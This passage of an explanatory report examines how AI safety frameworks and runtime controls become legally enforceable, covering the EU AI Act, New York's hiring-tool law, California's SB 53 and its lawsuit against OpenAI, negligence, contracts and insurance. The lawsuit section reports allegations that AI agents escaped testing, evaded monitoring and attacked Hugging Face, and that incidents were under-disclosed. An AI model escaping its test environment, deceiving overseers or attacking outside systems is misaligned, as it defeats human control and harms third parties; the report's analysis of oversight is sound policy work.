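The Act also requires a provider with reason to believe that its system breaks the rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. An employer with reason to think the CV-ranking program endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to correct failures, but because the standard is voluntary, a company that breaks it can lose at most its certificate.

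### A legal duty to have guardrails

The clearest EU requirement for guardrails is outside the high-risk rules. The Digital Omnibus added a ban, applicable since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers general image generators that lack "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to reliably prevent such output, if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible.

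Selling a capable image generator without adequate safeguards can be illegal in itself. Examples of suitable measures in the regulation's introductory text include runtime prompt guardrails, output controls, content filters, refusal training, and abuse detection. Under that text, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers must also respond when they observe or learn that people are getting around the safeguards.

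This approach requires a result but lets the provider choose the mechanism. If the law named a particular filter instead, that filter might be obsolete within a year. The approach works here partly because lawmakers could describe the forbidden output in some detail. An equivalent ban on "unfair" rankings of job applicants would be much harder to write.

### Who checks compliance

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the requirements. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III of the EU AI Act, including employment, providers do this themselves, and no outsider has to examine the system first. A company selling a CV-ranking system, for example, would check its own quality management system and technical file, sign a declaration that the system complies, attach the CE mark and register the system.

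Biometric systems may need to be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out assessments. A provider that has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards can either assess the system itself or use a notified body. If those standards don't exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. AI in a product such as a medical device goes through that product's assessment procedure, which often involves an outside body.

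The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, taking into account how well self-assessment has worked and whether enough notified bodies are available. Until then, companies judge their own hiring tools' compliance, which is closer to early Responsible Care than to ISO 14001. But a false declaration under the Act can lead to an investigation and a fine.

Changes to a system can also escape assessment. The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Paul and Nandy argue that routine changes, such as a new prompt or a rebuilt document collection, do not clearly count, although they can alter a system's behaviour considerably. The provider's continuing duty to manage risks should cover such changes, but nobody is required to check that it does.

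### Harmonised standards and ISO/IEC 42001

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following them is voluntary. If the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a system that conforms to the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities initially assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may use other methods but must then show that they meet the law.

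These standards will define much of what the Act leaves vague. If a standard specifies how to test robustness or what a hiring tool must log, most providers will probably follow it, because that is easier than defending their own method. The standards could therefore determine how much of the Act is implemented in the running system. If the standards bodies don't produce them, the Commission can under certain conditions write "common specifications", and providers that don't follow these must justify their own solution as equivalent.

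A company can use a management system certified to ISO/IEC 42001 to organise its work under the Act, but the certificate creates no presumption that its hiring tool complies. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC drafted a separate quality management standard for the Act, prEN 18286, and released it for public comment in October 2025.

A separate standard is needed because the Act's aims are narrower than ISO's. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company decide the scope, the controls and the acceptable level of risk. Under the Act, a provider must include every high-risk system in its quality management system, and the risks that count are those to other people. The provider also needs procedures that ISO had no reason to demand, such as those for notifying EU authorities of serious incidents. Even so, a company with good document control, internal audits and clear responsibilities would have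 done a substantial part of the work.

### Fines and the new timetable

A provider that breaks its high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, and the Digital Omnibus extended this concession to "small mid-caps", the next size up. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million can therefore be fined at most €3 million. Breaking one of the Act's bans, including the new one on sexual images, can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

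The Commission's AI Office will supervise many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can enter business premises, copy records, order a company to give it access to an AI system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding. The company can be fined for breaking them, whereas companies could not be fined for breaking the promises they made to the White House in 2023.

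The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the areas in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The European Union attributed the delay to late standards and guidance, and to member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
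| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the eight areas in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products covered by Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Older systems for private customers have no final deadline for meeting the high-risk duties. If the CV-ranking company first sells its program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new customers without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This spares companies from rebuilding products that were lawful at launch, but it also gives them a reason to sell early, and perhaps to postpone a major redesign that would make the program safer.

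### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City already has a mandatory rule for programs like the CV-ranking tool, but its record is discouraging. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool.

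The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, and no group is selected at a higher rate than white applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that tests the tool and publishes this result has complied and doesn't have to change the tool. The figure could still help a rejected applicant who sues for discrimination under other laws.

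For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may have used no automated tool. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, because the city's rules apply to a tool only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human conclusion. An employer can say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and an outsider has no way to check. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because it is impossible to tell from a missing report whether an employer is breaking the law or is not covered by it.

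An audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 examined the city's enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% did not reach the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

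Complaints are a poor way to detect this kind of violation because applicants rarely know that a program ranked them, especially if the employer has not notified them as the law requires. The penalties are also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, although each day of use can count as a separate violation.

Besides being compulsory, an effective law needs a way to establish who it applies to, an authority that looks for violations, and a requirement that affects the outcome. The AI Act does better than New York's law on the first, because a provider that declares its system low-risk has to register it, whereas a New York employer that makes a similar decision leaves no record. The Act also gives authorities stronger powers and allows much larger fines. But providers will do most of the checks before sale themselves, and the delay in setting up national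 authorities suggests the Act could have the same enforcement problem as New York.

### A control that the law requires on trains

US railways provide an example of a mandatory technical control. In September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been sending text messages. The railway's rules prohibited both texting and passing the signal, but nothing on the train enforced them.

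Congress responded within weeks with a law requiring positive train control on main lines that carry passengers or certain highly toxic materials. A computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position and speed and compares them with the signals and speed limits ahead. It calculates the train's stopping distance, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not respond in time. The computer is an enforcement point in the full sense because it acts before the train breaks the rule.

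The law names four events the system must be designed to prevent: collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, trains entering areas where people are working on the track, and trains passing through a switch left in the wrong position. The Federal Railroad Administration must certify each railway's system before it enters service. Railways must also report how often the system failed and how often it intervened as intended. AI developers have no comparable duty to report the actions their guardrails block.

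Several conditions made this possible. Engineers can measure a train's position and speed, and whether a signal is red is unambiguous. Everybody agrees that the four events are bad. The regulator had only 41 railways to supervise and already inspected them. Federal accident investigators had been recommending automatic train control since about 1970 and could point to a long series of deaths it would have prevented.

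Installation of positive train control was still slow after Congress required it. Congress set a deadline of the end of 2015 and then extended it, in some cases to the end of 2020. In December 2017 an Amtrak train entered a curve in Washington State at 78 miles per hour, where the limit was 30, and three people died. The railway had installed the equipment on that line but had not yet switched it on. The system did not cover all 57,536 required miles of track until December 2020, twelve years after the law passed.

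Some AI controls can be specified as precisely as train control. A regulator could require software to hold any payment above a set amount until a person approves it, or require developers to test highly capable agents only behind a network allowlist. Inspectors could try a forbidden payment or connection and see whether the control stops it. Most of the AI Act's requirements lack this precision. An inspector can test whether a stop button works, but can't determine whether a hiring tool is "appropriately" robust until someone else chooses a threshold. Koch found the same limit with the procurement agent's five rules, and making a vague rule mandatory does not remove it.

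### Proposals for frontier developers

The AI Act's high-risk duties mostly begin when a company sells a system or puts it into use, though separate rules cover general-purpose models. The worst incidents of 2026 happened before that point, while developers were training or testing their models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes US legislation that would apply during training and testing to the companies building the most advanced models.

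Under the plan, developers would have to assess the risks of their models and submit to outside testing, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block training runs it considered too dangerous. After creating a much stronger model, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

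The main weakness of company safety frameworks is that the company decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold. Mandatory outside testing would address this. On-site evaluators might also see failures that a company would not choose to publish. The waiting period is the easiest part to enforce, because an inspector could compare the date a model was finished with the records of its use. However, somebody would first have to define "much stronger".

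The most far-reaching power would be to block training. Officials would use it by legally ordering people to stop, so they would need to know about a training run before it was too late. They would also have to judge a model's dangers before it existed, probably from tests of smaller or earlier models. Wrongly blocking a model or wrongly allowing one could do serious harm. But a government that can act only after release cannot prevent a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in.

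Elon Musk and the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's call in September for a slowdown. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, a December report by Axios. Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes or controls its regulation for its own benefit. An established developer can spread the cost of evaluators and risk assessments over billions of dollars in revenue, which a new competitor cannot do. Large developers also employ many of the people who know how to test these models, so they could easily influence the tests.

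The objection is a good reason to examine any bill closely. Much would depend on whether it exempted small developers, who appointed and paid the evaluators, and whether companies could choose their own tests. But the objection does not show that the measures would fail to reduce risk, and a rule can benefit an established company and still be worth having. The plan would also restrict Anthropic, one of the few companies that train models at this level.

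Anthropic's own conduct suggests why a law might achieve more than a voluntary commitment. In the same essay, Amodei announced that the company would voluntarily wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities, but the waiting period he proposed for everyone is at least four times as long. A company that waits alone falls behind its competitors. A legal waiting period would delay its American competitors too, but it would not bind developers in China, so some of the competitive pressure would remain.

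## When can a voluntary framework be enforced in law?

Amodei's plan would need new legislation, but existing laws can give a voluntary framework legal force. Some of these laws require a developer to keep its published promises or penalize it for false ones. Courts, customers and insurers can also use a framework to judge whether a company took enough care.

### Laws that bind a developer to its own framework

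California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and it also requires disclosures about recognised standards. A developer is "large" if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and its group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

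The framework must cover topics including the thresholds the developer uses to identify catastrophic risks, the safeguards it applies, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks from using its models internally. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards. If it breaks its own framework, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The act can therefore apply to a running system, but only if the developer's framework includes commitments about how that system runs. Suppose a framework promises that agents in testing can connect only to an approved list of addresses. Leaving their network access unrestricted would then violate state law. If the framework promises only that managers will review network security every year, the developer can leave access unrestricted and still comply, as long as the managers do the review.

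Whether a company has broken its own framework can depend on how the framework is worded, as an early dispute showed. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as high-risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards its framework required, and had therefore broken SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, though it called its own wording "ambiguous". A company that drafts its own rules can leave them ambiguous, deliberately or not, and then argue for the reading that suits it.

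A law like this also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a prosecutor can use each specific promise against them. SB 53 limits this by requiring developers to address every required topic and to publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or the developer's compliance. These rules don't set a minimum level of safety, so a developer can still weaken its framework if it publicly explains why.

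Developers can also keep their stronger promises in a separate document. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that remained in place. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy does not violate the duty to comply with the statutory framework. The attorney general would instead have to show that the company had said something misleading.

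New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's approach. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what they had promised. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that replaced the prohibition with a duty to publish a framework and comply with it.

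| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| **Main duty** | Write, publish and comply with a framework | The same |
| **Deadline for reporting critical incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, with a shorter limit for imminent danger |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
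| **Who oversees it** | Attorney general | Attorney general, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

New York relies on its new office to counter developers' incentive to promise less. The office can make rules and will publish yearly reports on developers, and it could ask for more detail when frameworks become too vague to enforce. California depends more on its attorney general, whose office has had to acquire technical expertise. *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps* (Hirst and Hossain) describes that office's plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

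### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on other grounds on 16 November 2026, nine months after the Midas Project's complaint. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. Its caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

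The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. This decades-old law applies to all kinds of businesses, so prosecutors don't have to show that an AI law covers the conduct. "Unlawful" practices can include violations of other statutes, so a violation of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law.

SB 53 may fit the July incident poorly. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but the state would have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't require proof of death, bodily injury or increased catastrophic risk.

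The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that these statements were misleading because OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during testing, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026) reports that one alleged breach was the lack of the continuous monitoring that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for.

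If the state proves that allegation, a safety framework will have served as evidence in court against the company that wrote it. The state would only need to show that people could reasonably have understood the framework to describe what OpenAI did, even if it was neither a contract nor a statutory document.

The two sides also disagree about disclosure. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the state, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

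OpenAI objects to being singled out and says it has published technical reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, also reports that the company says it has improved safety since the summer. These improvements may affect what a court orders, but they do not answer the allegation that earlier statements were misleading. A stronger defence might be that a word like "robust" is too vague to be false. American courts often treat a company's vague praise of its own product as "puffery" that reasonable people do not rely on.

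### What a court could order

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, abate the nuisance, repay money it obtained improperly, and surrender any profits from the violations. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of the 80 incidents, the maximum would be 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 attacker actions that Headwaters Wire reports from the complaint, the maximum would be $88 million. Courts can also count misleading statements, which can be numerous when a company has many customers. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per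 violation.

A court order to change OpenAI's practices might matter more than any money California wins. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that the state is asking for such an order. A judge could require isolated test environments or live monitoring, and could punish the company for contempt if it later removed them. Those controls would then be legally enforceable, even if OpenAI had first adopted them voluntarily.

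The nuisance claim could lead to such an order even if the court found none of OpenAI's statements misleading, because it concerns interference with rights that the public shares. Courts disagree on how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing its dangers. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioids and overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson. California's law is more favourable to the state's case, but no court has settled whether it covers a developer's agents.

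Four days before the state filed its case, four nonprofits sued five AI developers under the same Unfair Competition Law. In its opening argument, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the companies' warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly, and makes little use of safety promises. The plaintiffs argue that the developers know their systems are dangerous and have no reliable way to control them.

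Private plaintiffs under this law must also show that they lost money or property as a result of the practice, and they cannot collect civil penalties. Even if the case fails, a company's lawyers may advise it to say less publicly about risk, because a frank warning could become evidence against it.

### Federal deception cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can also act against companies that break voluntary promises. The clearest precedent is the EU–US Privacy Shield, a framework for handling Europeans' personal data. Joining was voluntary, but American companies that joined had to declare publicly that they followed its principles, and the FTC could treat a false declaration as deception.

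The FTC brought such a case against Flo Health, which makes a fertility-tracking app. It alleged that Flo had promised to keep users' health data private but had shared it with outside analytics companies, including Facebook and Google, and had broken several Privacy Shield principles. Under a 2021 settlement, Flo had to get users' consent before sharing such data and commission an independent review of its privacy practices. A company that falsely advertises that it follows NIST's AI framework could face a similar case. But the FTC would have to determine what the claim meant, which is hard because a company can follow as few of the framework's 72 subcategories as it likes.

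The FTC can also act against "unfair" practices, even when a company has made no false statement. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition without reasonable safeguards to identify suspected shoplifters. The system had produced thousands of false matches, and staff had followed or confronted innocent customers. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

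Federal enforcement has two main weaknesses. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice, although it can seek penalties if the company later breaks a settlement order. Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order it had made a year earlier against Rytr, an AI writing service, because it considered the order an unjustified burden on innovation.

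### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects an organisation from liability if it followed a named framework. This gives organisations a reason to adopt a voluntary framework without requiring it.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, names NIST's Generative AI Profile. The act mainly prohibits developing or deploying AI with certain harmful intentions, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that cannot be cured.

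The defence is narrower than a general exemption for companies that follow NIST. It applies if a company discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with the NIST profile or another recognised framework. It also applies if the company finds the violation through user feedback or testing, including deliberate attempts to break the system.

Written policies alone would therefore probably not be enough, because the company also needs a review that works well enough to find the violation, though the act does not require a guardrail that would have prevented it. "Substantially complies" is also hard to apply to the Generative AI Profile, which suggests more than 200 actions and lets users choose among them. A company that chose twenty easy ones could at least argue that it had followed the profile as NIST intended. The question may rarely reach a court,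 because the act mostly punishes deliberate wrongdoing and the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and lending. A company had a defence if it discovered and cured a violation through feedback, testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The act also required companies using high-risk systems to run a risk-management programme, which would have made parts of the frameworks nearly compulsory.

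That version never took effect. Colorado first postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions, which is due to apply from January 2027. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them ask for human review. Companies therefore cannot rely on the old defence, although many AI compliance guides still describe it.

A legislature could draw on older cybersecurity laws to write a stronger safe harbour. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company that suffers a data breach has a defence against certain claims if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as one of NIST's. The company must "create, maintain, and comply with" the programme, so having a written programme it doesn't follow isn't enough. Montana's 2025 law on AI in critical infrastructure is weaker. It requires operators to write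 a risk-management policy that takes NIST's framework or a similar standard into account, but includes little on whether the policy has to work.

### Negligence and reasonable care

A person harmed by a company can sue it for negligence if it failed to take reasonable care. A voluntary framework may help a court decide what reasonable care required. If most comparable companies follow a practice that NIST recommends, a company that ignored it will find that decision harder to defend.

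Following common practice is not a complete defence. The leading American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), concerned two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The crews missed a weather warning because they had no working radios. Most tug owners did not supply radios and no law required them, but the court still held the owners of the two tugs liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting "new and available devices".

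The comparison with AI is close. Suppose most companies use procurement agents without a running total, and one agent splits a large purchase into small orders. A court could still find that a careful company would have added the total. Hand later expressed the reasoning as a formula. A company is careless if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. If the running total costs €20,000 a year and would prevent a 5% yearly chance of a €1 million loss, then P × L is €50,000 and the company should have installed it.

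A company that follows NIST's framework may have written down the probability of a harm (P) and the size of the loss (L). Its risk assessment could show that it took the danger seriously, or that it knew of the danger and chose to do nothing. This gives companies a second reason to keep their records vague, although having no assessment would also look careless.

A Canadian tribunal has applied the standard of reasonable care to a deployed AI system. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about discounted fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the passenger about C$812. A shop whose refund agent promised a customer €400 could expect a similar result.

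State prosecutors are now suing AI developers for negligence too. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a June 2026 suit that combines negligence with strict liability, deceptive practices, misrepresentation and public nuisance. Strict liability means a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, so following a framework would be a much weaker defence. Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation and wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

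Negligence law applies to what a system does, but usually only after someone has been harmed. The victim has to prove that the missing control would have prevented the harm, and the best evidence is often in the company's logs. In many places, the victim also cannot recover purely financial losses from a company they had no contract with.

### Contracts and public purchasing

A contract can make any framework binding on the company that signs it. This is powerful in public purchasing because a government can put the same terms into thousands of contracts.

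A voluntary framework can be enforced in law when a contract requires it, as in US defence contracting. NIST Special Publication 800-171 lists security requirements for sensitive government information on private companies' systems. It binds few companies by itself, but the Defense Department's contracts require contractors to implement it. A contractor that falsely claims to have implemented it can be liable under the False Claims Act for up to three times the government's loss.

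In January 2021, MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, reported a compliance score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant put the score at −142. The company did not correct its reported score until June 2023, after receiving a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in a 2025 settlement. The case began with a whistleblower, who received a share of the money. That reward makes the False Claims Act better at revealing missing controls than a law that relies on complaints from people who cannot see inside the company.

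AI contracts could work the same way if they were equally specific. A customer could require its supplier's agent to hold every payment above €5,000, keep the approval records for two years and allow yearly tests. A clause saying only that "the supplier shall follow the NIST AI Risk Management Framework" would give the customer much less to enforce. Small customers may be unable to get even that clause, because large AI developers usually offer them standard terms.

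Contract terms reflect what the stronger party wants, so a powerful customer can also use them to weaken safeguards. In early 2026 the US Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Regulators sometimes obtain commitments in exchange for approval. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Bonta signed a binding agreement with OpenAI when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement required several security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model, but it did not prevent the Hugging Face hack in July. Many developers have such a committee voluntarily, but OpenAI cannot abolish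 this one without breaking its agreement with the state.

### Insurance

An insurer can refuse cover, charge more or reject a claim if a company lacks particular controls. It has a financial reason to care whether those controls work, and it doesn't need a new law to require them.

Cyber insurers already hold companies to their statements about multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. The company had said in its insurance application that it used multi-factor authentication for administrators' access, but Travelers alleged that it used it only for the firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy as if it had never existed, so the company lost its cover in a dispute over a runtime control.

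An insurer could likewise ask whether a company's agents have spending limits and separate credentials. Pricing the risk is difficult, though, because insurers have few records of harm caused by AI agents, compared with decades of data on fires. Some have chosen to exclude the risk instead, which leaves them no reason to inspect a company's controls. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

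The largest risks may be uninsurable. The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint cites a November 2026 securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurance is therefore more promising for a company that uses an AI agent to handle refunds than for a developer training its most capable model.

### The EU code of practice

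The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models that companies adapt to many uses. Providers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group. The providers' duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

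The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet the duties. Independent experts wrote it with contributions from developers, governments and civil society. Signing is voluntary, but the Act lets signatories rely on the code to demonstrate compliance. This carries less legal weight than the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard gives. The Commission checks whether signatories keep their commitments and can take those commitments into account when it sets a fine.

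The code's safety and security chapter largely resembles a company safety framework but imposes more obligations. A signatory must define levels of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable, and not proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable. It must also give the Commission a report on each model and notify it of serious incidents. Suggested safeguards include filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use, and giving access to a model in stages. The code therefore covers controls on the running system, although the provider still chooses most of the thresholds and safeguards.

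OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, and it has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. If Meta does less than the Act requires, the Commission can order it to reduce a model's risks, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

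In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor to treat companies that had signed the EU code as compliant with state AI rules. SB 53, which he signed the following month, did not do this. Recognizing the code would spare companies duplicate paperwork, but California would then depend on the European Commission to enforce a code that the state cannot amend.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

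The American routes depend heavily on the states, and the Trump administration wants to limit what states can do. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order calling for "a minimally burdensome national standard" instead of 50 state ones (quoted in Dominican Republic Post, *California files lawsuit against OpenAI alleging lack of proper safeguards*, 2026, a repost of an Al Jazeera report). The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states with such laws.

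The federal government can override a state law through an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, but not through an executive order. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and a later attempt to put a ban into the annual defence bill also failed. The Justice Department has had more influence through the courts. In April 2026 it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act, weeks before the state replaced the act.

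SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the state laws most at risk of being overridden by a future federal law because they single out AI developers. General laws on deception, nuisance and negligence are safer, since the ban that the Senate rejected would have exempted laws that treat AI like other products. California's case against OpenAI under a general consumer law could therefore continue even if Congress overrode SB 53. The December order also directed officials to exempt states' own purchasing of AI from the federal law they were to draft.

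### Which routes reach the running system

| Route | What the organisation can be liable for | Effect on runtime controls |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Breaking its published framework | Only on controls that the framework promises |
| Deception law | Misleading the public | Directly on statements only, though an order can add controls |
| Unfairness and public nuisance | Harmful conduct, whatever it promised | A court can order controls or stop a system |
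| Texas's safe harbour | Prohibited uses of AI | Encourages testing and review, but requires no guardrail |
| Negligence | Harm from lack of reasonable care | Indirect, through the threat of damages |
| Contracts | Breaking a term | As strong and specific as the term |
| Insurance | Loss of cover | As strong and specific as the policy's conditions |
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | Failing to assess and reduce systemic risks | The Commission can order safeguards or withdraw a model |

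Of these routes, only unfairness, public nuisance and the EU AI Act allow a court or regulator to demand a control that the company never promised in any document. All three are slow compared with an AI agent. California sued four months after a break-in that lasted about two and a half days, and a judgment could take years. These routes are mainly useful for making companies install controls before the next incident.

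Contracts are the most precise way to enforce a framework, because a customer can specify what the limits are, what must be logged and how compliance is tested. When a law relies on a company's own promises, the company largely decides how precise they are. If OpenAI had promised that its test agents could reach only listed addresses, California could compare that promise with the network logs. OpenAI's alleged assurances were about robust monitoring and strict control, so the state first has to persuade a court of what those words meant.

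## How can an outsider check that a control exists and works?

A contract that requires a supplier's AI agent to hold large orders for approval is of little use if the customer cannot check whether the agent does so. The supplier can easily provide its written policy, but it needs different evidence to show that the agent held every large order last year.

### Four claims about one control

Suppose the supplier's policy requires a person to approve any order above €5,000. The supplier could make four claims about this rule, each stronger than the last.

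| Claim | Evidence it needs | Are documents alone enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A policy exists | A dated, approved policy | Yes |
| A control was designed | A specification of the approval gate, and the installed code or settings | Mostly |
| The control ran | System records of individual orders over a period | No |
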